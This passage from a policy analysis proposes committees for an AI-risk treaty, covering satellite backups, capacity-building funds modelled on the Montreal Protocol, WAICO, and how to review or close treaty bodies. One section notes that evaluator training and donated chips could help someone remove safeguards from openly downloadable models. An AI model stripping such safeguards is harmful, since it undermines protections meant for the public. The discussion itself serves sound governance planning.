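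The convention should therefore count computing power wherever it is, and require governments to declare the chips on board a satellite before they approve its launch. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty already makes governments responsible for authorising private satellites. The body that enforces limits on training should do this work, but the continuity committee also has reason to follow it because SpaceX also runs Starlink. A single security failure could affect both a large AI system and the network people rely on as a backup.

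### An illustrative mandate

The following mandate is an illustration:

> The Space Continuity Committee shall not own or operate spacecraft. It shall, in order of priority:
>
> (a) within one year, recommend backup arrangements for satellite communication, navigation and timing, seek agreements with existing bodies to provide them, and test them every year with the duty office;
>
> (b) advise the Knowledge Preservation Committee on off-Earth copies of records that already have readable copies in at least three regions on Earth; and
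>
> (c) report every five years on the progress of space settlements towards self-sufficiency, and compare their cost with that of refuges on Earth. It shall not fund construction of settlements.

Task (a) is ready now and would justify most of the budget. A working group of the resilience committee could probably do it just as well, because the same hospitals and grid operators would take part in both sets of tests. If the parties prefer a separate committee, it should include people who run satellite networks and people who depend on them, under the same conflict-of-interest rules that apply to AI developers.

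Task (b) needs only occasional advice. If a lander has room for a few grams of discs at little cost, the parties might as well use it, but they should not delay a regional archive to pay for one on the Moon.

Task (c) needs a test that enthusiasts cannot easily relax. The committee could call a settlement self-sufficient only after it had gone ten years without any delivery from Earth. On Mars, at least four launch opportunities would pass unused while the settlers grew their own food, repaired their own air systems and brought up children.

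## A capacity-building committee

Every party to an AI-risk convention would have to carry out the convention's duties, and many would lack the staff to do so. Poorer countries would probably care more about a capacity-building committee than about the other three, so the committee's terms could affect how many of them join the convention.

### What a state would need

If the convention limited the training of powerful models and required governments to report serious incidents, each government would need at least five things, some of which neighbouring countries could share.

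| Need | Purpose | Could neighbours share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal drafting | Turn treaty duties into national law, with penalties | Partly, by starting from the same model law |
| Regulators | Inspect data centres and question companies | Rarely, because they need legal authority in the country |
| Model evaluators | Test what a model can do and whether its safeguards work in local languages | Yes |
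| Incident responders | Trace an intrusion and restore services | Partly, though each country needs its own contact point |
| Secure computing | Run tests without letting anyone steal the model | Yes |

Drafting laws costs little but is easy to neglect. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges every party to write its bans into national law, and the OPCW has long offered legal advice and sample texts. Yet 25 years after the treaty took effect, dozens of parties lacked laws covering all the main requirements. Without such laws, a government may be unable to prosecute someone for an act the treaty forbids.

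Evaluators are harder to find, because AI companies pay far more than ministries. If 20 small countries each hired five, they would need 100. A regional centre might do the same work with 20 evaluators. Each ministry would still need somebody who could understand a test report, and the members would have to trust the country that hosted the centre.

### Safety skills and a share of the benefits

Developing countries usually mean much more than this by capacity-building. They also want computing power for local companies, courses for programmers, models that work in their languages, and help with using AI in schools and hospitals. A state doesn't need any of these to carry out the convention.

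They have good reasons to want both in one bargain. Most of them have no company that could train a dangerous model, so limits on training would affect them little now but might stop them from catching up later. The convention would make them safer even if they stayed outside it, as long as the United States and China complied, so a share of the benefits gives them a reason to join. They also have the most leverage before they ratify, and they have seen richer countries keep promises late. In 2009 those countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but first reached that figure in 2022.

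The drawback is that a government willing to pay for another country's inspectors may refuse to pay for that country's AI industry, and the dispute could delay both kinds of support. Pairing two mechanisms helped to stall both of them under the Biological Weapons Convention.

Governments had a version of this argument in 2025, while negotiating the terms of the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI. China and the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, were negotiating jointly, and in June they told other delegations that they could not support the draft, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). They wanted arrangements that prioritized helping developing countries write their own AI policies, laws and regulations, along with capacity-building to spread the benefits more evenly. They also wanted states to stay in charge, which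 worried Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, because it left little room for anyone else.

The General Assembly adopted the final text, Resolution 79/325, on 26 August 2025. It requires the panel to be balanced between regions and to have one co-chair from a developing country, and it puts gaps in AI capacity on the Dialogue's agenda. It did not create a fund or a body to help governments write their laws, so the group did not get the practical support it had asked for. Its members would probably press harder for it in negotiations on an AI-risk convention, which would impose duties on them.

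### A committee that coordinates

The parties to the climate convention created the Paris Committee on Capacity-building in December 2015. Its job is to identify the skills and institutions that developing countries lack, and to reduce duplication among the organisations that offer help. It has 12 members, two from each of the UN's five regional groups, one from the least developed countries and one from the small island states. They serve for two years and decide by consensus. The committee first met in May 2017, about a year and a half after its creation.

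The committee mostly collects and shares information. It has produced a toolkit that governments can use to assess their own capacity gaps, and it runs a network of organisations that provide training. It also organises a programme of events at the annual climate conference. It has no money for grants, and its meetings and events are paid for from the secretariat's budget and voluntary contributions.

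There is little evidence of what the committee has achieved. The parties reviewed it in 2019 and extended it for five years, so they presumably found it useful. But no evaluation appears to have measured what officials have learned to do as a result. Such a study would be difficult because a ministry that improves may also have had help from several other donors, which makes it hard to isolate the committee's effect.

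Coordination can still be worth its modest cost. If five donors all offer courses on AI ethics and none helps with legal drafting, the committee should point this out, even if it has no money to fill the gap itself.

### A committee that controls money

The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' costs of complying with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. China and India did not sign the protocol in 1987 but joined in 1991 and 1992, after the parties had agreed to create the fund. The money probably brought in two states that the treaty badly needed.

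An Executive Committee of seven developed and seven developing countries runs the fund. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, it plans the budget, sets the criteria for projects and reviews how they perform. It approves every project that costs more than $500,000. If a country disagrees with a decision on a smaller request, the committee reviews the case. The chair alternates each year between the two groups, and the fund pays for the developing members' travel.

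The parties agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, or about $322 million a year. Much of the money has gone into converting factories, but it also pays for national ozone offices and for training technicians and customs officers, according to the Multilateral Fund. The offices may be the most useful precedent for AI, because a customs officer trained to recognise a banned refrigerant achieves little if nobody in government is responsible for acting on what the officer finds.

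| | Paris Committee | Executive Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 12, by region and vulnerability | 14, half developed and half developing |
| Decisions | Consensus | Consensus, then a double majority |
| Main task | Find gaps and share information | Approve and check projects |
| Money to distribute | None | About $322 million a year |
| Evidence of results | Activities and a renewed mandate | Measured cuts in chemicals |

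The fund's results are much easier to see. In 2012 the consultancy ICF International evaluated it for the parties and judged it broadly effective. Developing countries had stopped nearly all their production and use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, by the 2010 deadline. The fund was not the only cause, since chemical companies had developed substitutes and the protocol allowed trade restrictions against countries outside it.

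Some of the gains were also less secure than they looked. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising again, and the next year they traced about half of the rise to eastern China, where the fund had paid factories to stop making it. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. Scientists could detect the rise because they were measuring the gas in the air, but an AI fund would have no equivalent monitoring unless the parties created it.

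A factory also needs converting only once, while AI evaluators need a salary every year and new training whenever the models change. An AI fund would therefore have to plan for ongoing costs.

The parties would also have to choose between creating their own fund and using an existing one. EIA UK (2025), the British branch of an environmental campaign group, compares the Multilateral Fund with the Global Environment Facility, which serves six conventions and takes only broad guidance from each. Sharing a fund requires fewer staff, but an AI convention would then compete for attention with the other treaties that use it.

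### How the double majority works

The Executive Committee tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, its terms of reference require a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, including a majority of the developed-country members voting and a majority of the developing-country members voting.

When all 14 members vote, a proposal needs ten votes to reach two-thirds, including at least four from each group of seven.

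| Developing members in favour | Developed members in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 9 | Fails, too few votes |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails, no majority of developed members |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Passes |
| 7 | 4 | 11 | Passes |

Any proposal with 11 votes has at least four from each group, since neither group has more than seven votes. At full attendance, the second condition therefore changes the result only when a proposal gets exactly 10 votes, split seven to three. This means four members of one group can block a proposal by themselves, where a plain two-thirds rule would require five.

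The condition matters more when members are absent. If all seven developing members attend but only three developed ones do, a two-thirds rule alone would let the developing members approve their own grants with seven of the ten votes. Under the double majority, they also need two of the three developed members. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* explains that the rule is meant to prevent either donors or recipients from dominating the fund.

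The committee has almost always reached consensus in practice. The voting rule probably helps, because each group knows that it can't outvote the other.

An AI fund would need different groups. China counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, but it is one of the two leading AI powers, and other recipients might object if it competed with them for training grants. The parties could instead divide the seats between states that pay into the fund and states eligible for its grants, and let each state choose its group for three years at a time.

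### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has founded an organisation that already offers some of this help. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, had signed by the end of the month (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). In August China counted 38 founders, none from the G7 or the European Union.

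The Russian analyst Anna Sytnik describes the agreement's text in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column for the newspaper Kommersant. WAICO has two permanent organs, a council and a secretariat. Each member has one vote in the council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its money can come from annual dues, income from joint projects, and gifts from governments, companies or individuals.

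Its tasks include training specialists, running joint projects and matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists common technical standards and support for open-source software. The day after the signing, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Sytnik also mentions centres for applying AI and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

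These are real benefits, though 5,000 places spread evenly over the Group of 77 would be fewer than 40 per country. It is unclear how many would be for learning to test models or respond to incidents.

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Russia accepted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). Many other founders had not yet ratified when Sytnik wrote her column in the autumn.

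Sytnik's main criticism is that equal votes do not give members equal influence over how WAICO prepares its decisions. Its headquarters are in Shanghai, and the agreement requires regional balance in choosing the chair and staff but no fixed rotation. WAICO has no permanent scientific body, even though it intends to work on technical standards. The agreement doesn't cap any donor's share of the budget, require a public register of gifts or provide a procedure for conflicts of interest. Sytnik sees the organisation partly as a continuation of China's long effort to spread its own standards. Her criticism is more persuasive because she writes from a founding member and still recommends that Russia take part.

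Membership could also be treated as choosing a side. Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries in both could lose their place in the American group. A committee under a treaty that included both powers might spare smaller states this choice, because they could accept training without joining either side.

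### What the United Nations offers

In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI capacity-building that China had proposed. It encourages cooperation but does not require anyone to pay. China and Zambia then founded a group of governments to promote the subject at the UN. Guterres has asked for a voluntary global fund for AI, with a target of $3 billion, about three times the Multilateral Fund's current three-year budget.

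Guterres attended the founding of WAICO and called it a "natural development" of China's earlier proposals, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He evidently regards the Chinese organisation and the UN's work as compatible, but they could easily duplicate each other.

The UN's most prominent new effort is the AI for Good Global Commission. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, launched it in July 2026 with Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the ITU. Stokel-Walker reports that the commission's 40 or more members include heads of state, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. The commission is meant to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides, but it can't make rules. The American and Chinese governments do not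 take part.

Company executives could offer computing or software quickly, without waiting for a conference to agree. But their companies also sell these products, and the commission has no members from civil society or universities. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert at the London School of Economics, argues that organisations working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear about harm. The commission is modelled on a similar body on broadband, founded in 2010. After 15 years of that body's advocacy, about a quarter of the world's people were still offline, which is a reason for modest expectations.

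None of these efforts is meant to prepare governments to carry out a treaty on catastrophic risk. A new committee should leave general training to them and fund work they don't cover, such as legal drafting and secure testing.

### When help spreads danger

Some training in AI safety could also help people cause harm. An evaluator who checks whether a model would help someone make a pathogen has to know which questions are dangerous and recognise a correct answer. Someone who learns to find gaps in a model's safeguards could exploit them.

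Computing power raises a similar problem. Suppose the committee gives a country 100 advanced chips for testing models. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is:

100 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations a year

European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The country's chips would need about eight years to perform that many, so its testing centre could not easily become a frontier developer. But the same chips might take less than a day to remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. Limiting the number of chips therefore makes it harder for the centre to develop a frontier model but does almost nothing to prevent it from removing safeguards.

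The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties contain older versions of this bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains a similar promise about chemistry.

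Peaceful nuclear assistance has sometimes contributed to weapons. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, used a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. In 2014 the political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that states that received IAEA assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This may be partly because governments that already want a bomb have reason to ask for such help. Most IAEA assistance is for subjects such as medicine and farming, which suggests that the subject of the assistance matters more than the amount.

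After India's test, supplier countries formed a group to coordinate their nuclear exports. The Australia Group, founded in 1985, does the same for chemicals and biological materials. Iran and other developing countries have long complained that such groups break the promise of exchange, because a few mostly rich states decide in private who may buy what. The members reply that the chemical treaty also forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons. Both sides can cite the treaty, which contains both duties but no procedure for deciding individual cases.

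An AI-risk convention could provide for a capacity-building committee, with safeguards that vary with the danger of the help given. Help with legal drafting and incident response needs hardly any safeguards. Evaluators could practise on harmless substitutes, such as a test in which the model must keep a dummy password secret. To work with real models, they could log in to a secure centre that records their work and keeps the model weights. A country that received chips could agree to report how it used them and admit inspectors.

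Developing countries would have reasonable objections. A supplier that controls remote access can switch it off during a dispute. Screening people by nationality would exclude honest researchers because of their governments. Recipients would also have to accept inspectors in a small testing centre, while companies in the supplier countries ran far larger data centres. In January 2025 the United States announced export rules that would have given close allies almost free access to advanced chips and capped sales to most other countries, which had no vote. It withdrew the rules that May, but a future government could write similar ones.

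The convention could address much of this by applying the same rules to every testing centre, including those in rich countries, and by letting the committee, rather than the supplier, decide on refusals. Regional centres with their own copies of some models would reduce dependence on a single country, though each copy is another target for thieves. No committee could force the United States or China to export chips, so the committee should promise access only to equipment it controls.

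### An illustrative mandate

The illustrative mandate below goes further than that of the high-seas agreement's capacity-building committee, which can only make recommendations. It leaves emergency assistance to the resilience committee.

> The Capacity-building Committee shall help Parties acquire the laws, staff and equipment they need to carry out this Convention. Seven members shall come from Parties that contribute to its fund and seven from Parties eligible for its grants. It shall:
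>
> (a) assess a Party's needs within six months of a request;
>
> (b) approve grants by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group;
>
> (c) keep one account, financed by agreed contributions, for duties under this Convention and another, financed by voluntary contributions, for wider access to AI;
>
> (d) apply the same safeguards to contributors and recipients, and give written reasons within 60 days for refusing a request; and
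>
> (e) test what recipients can do before each grant, and again one and three years after it.

The two accounts are a compromise on the single bargain. The treaty would cover both of developing countries' demands, and a dispute over computing for industry would not stop the payments for inspectors. Developing countries might reasonably object that the voluntary account could stay empty. Contributors could address this by pledging a minimum sum before the convention opened for signature. If 100 parties each needed $1 million a year for their duties, the first account would cost $100 million a year, less than a third of the Multilateral Fund's budget.

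The tests in (e) should measure skills, because a committee can run many workshops without improving anything.

| Skill | Easy to count | Better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Legal drafting | Advisers sent | Treaty duties that national law now covers |
| Model evaluation | People trained | Planted flaws that a team finds without help |
| Incident response | Exercises held | Hours taken to trace and stop a simulated intrusion |
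| Secure computing | Chips delivered | Whether hired testers can steal a dummy model |

The OPCW already tests laboratories by sending them samples without revealing the contents, and only laboratories that keep passing these tests may analyse samples from real inspections. A similar test for AI would give several national teams the same model with hidden flaws and compare what they find.

A good score doesn't prove that the training caused it, because some teams would probably improve without the grant by taking courses that other donors offer. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 countries apply and the fund can pay for 20 in the first year. The committee could choose by lottery, exempting any country with an urgent need from the draw, and test both groups a year later. If 14 of the trained teams and nine of the waiting teams passed, the training would account for about five of the 14 passes,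 though with groups this small the difference could be luck. The committee would need to combine results from several rounds before drawing a firm conclusion.

The test after three years would show whether the government had kept the skills. An evaluator who passes every exam may soon leave for a company that pays several times as much. If most of a country's trained staff have left by then, the committee should consider paying part of their successors' salaries before it pays for another course.

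## Checking whether committees work, and changing or closing them

A test three years after a grant shows whether the grant worked. The conference also has to judge whether each committee is worth keeping, including those with no money to give. Most treaty bodies can show plenty of activity, but it is much harder to show that governments acted differently because of it.

### What a conference can count

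| Measure | What a good figure suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations the conference adopts | Governments accept the advice | A committee can improve its score by recommending very little |
| Action by states | The advice reached ministries | Some governments would have acted anyway |
| Time from request to result | The committee keeps up with its subject | Members may finish the easy requests first |
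| Attendance | Members think the meetings matter | Some may come to prevent a decision |
| Few vacant seats | Governments care who serves | A political quarrel can hold up nominations |
| Money received against budget | Donors value the work | Donors may be short of money themselves |
| Cost | The committee is cheap to run | The figure leaves out delegates' time |

The climate talks in Bonn in June 2026 show how far these measures can diverge. Attendance was high, with 4,198 government delegates registered. But on many items they could not agree on a document to send to the next session, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–18 June 2026* (2026). They did agree on a draft decision about the Technology Executive Committee, noting that its recommendations "may inform" governments. An evaluator could count that decision as advice adopted, even though it doesn't require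 anyone to act.

Funding figures need similar care. For 2026 and 2027, the secretariat had approved spending of about $10.7 million for its work on trading emission cuts between countries, but only $2.1 million was available. This shortfall does not prove that governments thought the work useless, because they were arguing at the time over whether the core budget, donations or user fees should cover it.

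All but one of these measures describe a committee's outputs or the resources it uses. A committee's effect is a change that would not have happened without it. The Bonn delegates noted that seven adaptation proposals from the least developed countries had passed their technical checks but would get no money in the current funding period. The checks were an output, but they had not protected anyone from a flood. *Achieving a More Effective UNFCCC Process* (2025), from the American climate think tank C2ES, proposes judging progress mainly by the impact of policies that governments have carried out. That is the right aim, but evaluators would still have to work out how much of the impact came from the treaty.

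Judging a committee's work is even harder when the emergencies it is meant to prevent are rare. Suppose AI incidents would shut down hospitals twice a decade on average, and a resilience committee halves that rate. Seeing only one shutdown in ten years would be weak evidence that the committee worked, because there would be a 41% chance of seeing one or none even if it had achieved nothing, assuming the incidents are independent. Evaluators would learn more from exercises and surprise tests, which they can repeat every few months.

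### What studies have found

In 2022, a team led by Steven Hoffman of York University in Toronto published a review of 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. It found that treaties on trade and finance had generally done what states intended, but most others had not. In those other fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature studied that seemed to make treaties more effective. This is a reason to doubt that committees that can only advise will help much. However, the review compared whole treaties, so it cannot show whether a weak treaty would have done even worse without its committees.

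Research on the committees themselves is more encouraging. In 2020 Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons published a study of the UN human rights committees, which question governments every few years about their own reports. Using the reports, the reviews and local media coverage, Creamer and Simmons found evidence that repeated reviews had contributed to better protection of rights. The committees could not punish anyone, but domestic campaigners could use the committees' comments. Governments that report regularly may also be more willing to improve, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

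A committee's survival is poor evidence that it is useful. In 2018 the political scientist Julia Gray classified about 70 international economic organisations by how active they were. Just over half were working properly and about a tenth were effectively dead. The other 38%, which she called zombies, still operated but made little progress towards their goals. Organisations did better when they had some independence and could attract good staff. A conference could apply a simple version of her test by asking when each committee last sent it something that led a government to act.

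### Overlap in the climate convention

The climate convention has 15 to 20 specialised bodies, depending on whether one counts the boards of funds and the remaining committees of the Kyoto Protocol. These bodies have added to a workload that was already growing. According to UNFCCC's *Options for reducing overlapping items on the provisional agendas* (2024), the number of agenda items rose by 50% for the conferences and by 87% for the two standing subsidiary bodies between 1995 and 2023. The number of workshops and other events required by earlier decisions reached a record 44 in 2023.

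The specialised bodies explain only part of this growth. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement each added a conference, which often discusses the same subject as the original one, and unfinished items return at the next session. But the specialised bodies do add to the growth, because each produces reports and governments then negotiate over how to respond. C2ES (2025) found that a list of the tasks governments had assigned up to the 2025 conference was about 200 pages long.

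Some subjects fall under several bodies. The secretariat compiled a report for the Paris Committee on Capacity-building and other users on what all the specialised bodies and climate funds had done to build capacity (UNFCCC, 2026). Governments also asked an expert group for the least developed countries to work with the Adaptation Committee and the Standing Committee on Finance on an overview of support for national adaptation plans. Such cooperation makes sense, but in the adaptation case it means that the members of three bodies have to agree on a text.

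Reviews are supposed to correct such problems. The parties began their second review of the finance committee in 2023 and meant to finish it that year, but they have disagreed ever since over what role the Paris Agreement's conference should play in it. In June 2026 they postponed it again, along with the review of the Adaptation Committee. Both committees kept working in the meantime, so blocking a review lets a weak committee continue unchanged and can keep a good one from getting improvements it may need.

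### Attempts at reform in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the secretariat set out more ambitious options in UNFCCC (2025). Specialised bodies could report every two or three years instead of annually, and the conference could review them all at the same time. Governments could also close agenda items that had made no progress. Some parties objected that planning several years ahead might break the draft rules of procedure and restrict future conference presidents.

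The changes that followed were smaller. UNFCCC's *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026) lists stricter time limits for speeches, joint opening and closing sessions, training for negotiators, and a single registration system for workshops. These save time but leave all the existing bodies in place. In Bonn, a group of Latin American countries proposed that outside experts review the whole process, but the Arab Group opposed this. South Africa objected to removing agenda items arbitrarily. The delegates put off the wider discussion until June 2027.

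They did reduce the schedule a little, through two changes from which nobody stood to lose much. They recommended that future reviews of capacity-building under the Kyoto Protocol take place only when the parties see a need, and that the next two discussions of links between the technology and finance bodies wait until 2029 and 2032.

A shortage of money may force harder choices. The United States' withdrawal will cut core contributions by 21%, or €16.9 million, over 2028 and 2029. The secretariat has also begun to check its tasks for duplication, according to IISD's *UN80 update addresses efforts to reform environmental governance* (2026).

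The November conference in Antalya added political pressure. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that governments took decisions on many separate items but failed to adopt an overall political agreement. Panama had asked for a path to simple majority voting. National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making* quotes Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, as saying that "you also need consensus to change consensus". Merging two committees faces the same difficulty.

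On 3 December Simon Stiell, the head of the climate secretariat, called for more continuity between presidencies, year-round contact with governments and better tracking of governments' promises (Down To Earth's *After COP31 failure, UN climate chief calls for overhaul of climate diplomacy*). These ideas might make decisions more coherent, but year-round contact could mean even more meetings.

### Who loses when meetings multiply

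Additional meetings burden poorer countries most, because they send the smallest delegations. The climate secretariat now allows six negotiations at once instead of four, so a country with two negotiators can follow only a third of the simultaneous talks, down from half. Several governments told the secretariat that this makes the process less inclusive. ecbi (2024), a programme that trains climate negotiators, adds that the most vulnerable states can no longer afford to host the annual conferences.

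One argument for specialised bodies is that they give small and poor countries places they would not otherwise have. Reserved seats let a small island state question a donor directly, and the expert group on the least developed countries deals with problems that a larger meeting might ignore. These countries seem to agree. In Bonn, the least developed countries proposed keeping the climate convention's programme on cutting emissions as a permanent agenda item and creating a mechanism or committee to turn its discussions into action. The Korea Times' *Can climate diplomacy build on collapse of COP31?* (2026) also reports that small vulnerable states value the annual conferences as a chance to draw attention to their situation and seek financial help.

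Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of meeting. The burden comes mostly from negotiations open to every party, where a country that stays away risks missing a decision that affects it. A committee with a few funded seats places less of a burden on countries without a seat. But one member may represent more than 40 of the least developed countries, so such a committee works only if that member has the time and staff to consult them. The conference can also limit the extra work by discussing all its committees' reports under one agenda item.

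### Replacing a body, or letting it lapse

The parties to the biodiversity convention have twice replaced a temporary working group with a standing body. In 2004 they created a working group to review how governments were carrying out the convention. It met five times before they replaced it in 2014 with the Subsidiary Body on Implementation, which took over the reviews and could also serve the convention's protocols. In 2024 they did much the same for a working group on Indigenous peoples' traditional knowledge, which had existed since 1998. A standing body does not depend on repeated renewals, but it is harder to close.

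The Council of Europe used a fixed term to separate studying an AI treaty from negotiating one. In September 2019 it set up a temporary committee to study whether a treaty was feasible. That committee's mandate ended in December 2021, and the ministers replaced it with a new committee to negotiate the text, as Hoxtell describes. The two committees had similar structures, but the change of mandate made it clear that the study was over.

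When parties decide by consensus, an end date can leave a body's future unresolved. In 2022 the climate parties agreed to run their programme on cutting emissions until 2026 and then decide whether to continue it. In Antalya they reached no decision. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) cites an Indian think tank, the Centre for Science and Environment, which says Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft. At the same conference, the parties extended another programme, on helping workers and communities through the shift to clean energy, by three years. Its supporters also wanted a new mechanism to carry out this work. Stiell says the parties decided to start the mechanism in phases, but the think tank says talks on its structure, mandate and funding are deadlocked until at least June 2027.

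The Clean Development Mechanism shows how long it can take to close a body that handles money and contracts. Under the Kyoto Protocol, it let projects in poorer countries earn credits for cutting emissions, which richer countries could buy. Projects cannot earn these credits for cuts made after 2020, but the mechanism's operation was still on the climate agenda in June 2025 because its board has to deal with unprocessed credits, account holders and unspent fees. Some governments also want to close the Kyoto Protocol's conference, but others point to tasks it still has to complete.

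The mechanism also paid a share of its proceeds to the Adaptation Fund. In 2018 the parties decided that the fund should eventually serve only the Paris Agreement. By June 2026 they had largely settled the transfer, but richer countries would not approve it without a deal on board seats. The parties agreed on the arrangements in Antalya, eight years after the 2018 decision. An AI-risk convention could shorten such delays by deciding, when it creates a committee, who will inherit its records, money and contracts.

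### Four committees or fewer

The parties to an AI-risk convention could create a separate committee for each of the four subjects, create one committee with working groups to cover them all, or leave most of the work to existing organisations. The figures below are based on the earlier costs for a 15-member committee with one official, and on the assumptions that a single committee would need three officials and that its working groups would meet online.

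| | Four committees | One committee with working groups | Agreements with existing organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | About $2.3 million | About $1 million | $200,000 for one official, plus payments to partners |
| Seats for members | 60 | 15 | None |
| Main advantage | Each subject has its own experts | One agenda and one report | Trained staff and equipment already exist |
| Main drawback | Overlap and more negotiations | Urgent work may crowd out slow work | The conference cannot give partners orders |

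With four committees there are six pairs, and each pair has at least one task that both could claim.

| Committees | Where they would collide | Who should lead |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience and knowledge preservation | What to archive from an incident report, and when | Resilience until the weakness is repaired, then knowledge preservation |
| Resilience and space | Tests of backup communications in hospitals | Resilience |
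| Resilience and capacity-building | Training for incident responders | Capacity-building, to a standard set by resilience |
| Knowledge preservation and space | Copies on the Moon | Knowledge preservation |
| Knowledge preservation and capacity-building | Access to stored models for testing | Capacity-building, within the archive's access rules |
| Space and capacity-building | Satellite terminals for poorer countries | Capacity-building |

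The convention could give the conference's bureau (the small group of elected officers who manage its business between sessions) 30 days to settle any other dispute. The conference could reverse the bureau's decision at its next meeting. Until the bureau decided, the stricter secrecy rule would apply to disputed documents, but nobody could hold back an urgent warning. If there were only one committee, its chair could settle most of these questions in an afternoon.

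A single committee would have trouble handling money, however. Developing countries would want the equal representation that the Multilateral Fund gives them, which is a poor basis for choosing experts on satellites or archives. Members might also spend most of their time on grant applications. Two committees would work better, one for capacity-building and one for recovery, with working groups on resilience, knowledge preservation and space. They would cost about $1.6 million a year on the same assumptions, and there would be only one pair of committees that could conflict.

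The recovery committee would still tend to neglect archives in a year with many cyberattacks. Its terms of reference could reserve one of the two yearly meetings for long-term work. Developing countries might object to having 30 seats instead of 60, so the working groups should have funded places for them. If one group outgrew the committee, the conference could make it independent. Experience under the climate convention suggests that adding a body is much easier than removing one, which is a good reason to start with two.

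Existing organisations could carry out many of the practical tasks under either arrangement. For example, the UN Environment Programme hosts the Climate Technology Centre, which advises developing countries on technology, while the parties to the climate treaty decide what the centre does. In 2025 the parties extended the centre's term to 2041 and began selecting its host. An evaluation panel compared the proposals, and in June 2026 the delegates recommended that the Environment Programme continue as host. An agreement will set out each side's responsibilities and the financial arrangements.

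The selection nearly failed over an unrelated dispute, because the Arab Group withheld its approval until delegates gave other technology items equal attention. An AI-risk convention should therefore let its secretariat extend a contract for a year if the conference fails to choose a partner in time. Contracts for archives or emergency communications should also require the partner to report test results and hand over essential records if it withdraws.

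### A review timetable

Many treaty bodies go about five years between major reviews. An AI committee set up in November 2021 would have reached its first review in November 2026, with terms of reference written a year before ChatGPT's release. Regulators of new technology face what Hoxtell calls the pacing problem. They know little about the technology's effects at first, but if they wait to learn more, companies and users may settle into habits that are hard to change. Frequent reviews let them regulate early and correct mistakes, though reviewing everything every few months would create the workload the committees are supposed to avoid.

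The answer is to review the technical guidance often and the mandate less often. The following timetable is an illustration.

| When | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Committee | Update incident categories, tests and technical guidance |
| Every year | Secretariat | Publish the seven measures for each committee |
| After 18 months | Outside evaluators | Ask a random sample of 20 governments what they changed because of the advice, and check their answers |
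| After two years | Conference | Keep, change or merge the committee |
| After 42 months | Outside evaluators | Repeat the study and compare the results |
| After four years | Conference | Renew the mandate, or let it expire |

A third of the parties could also demand an early review, for instance after a serious incident that the committee had not anticipated in its guidance. The evaluators should report six months before each decision, so that governments have time to read their findings. They should also ask what the committee has stopped doing, since a committee that adds tasks without dropping any will eventually do all of them badly.

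The expiry date makes sense only if the conference can vote on renewal, as the model clause would allow. The conference might still run out of time, so the mandate should continue for another year if delegates have not voted by the deadline. If they vote against renewal, the secretariat would use that year to transfer contracts and unspent money. The archives would stay with their custodians, and the duty office would keep answering calls.
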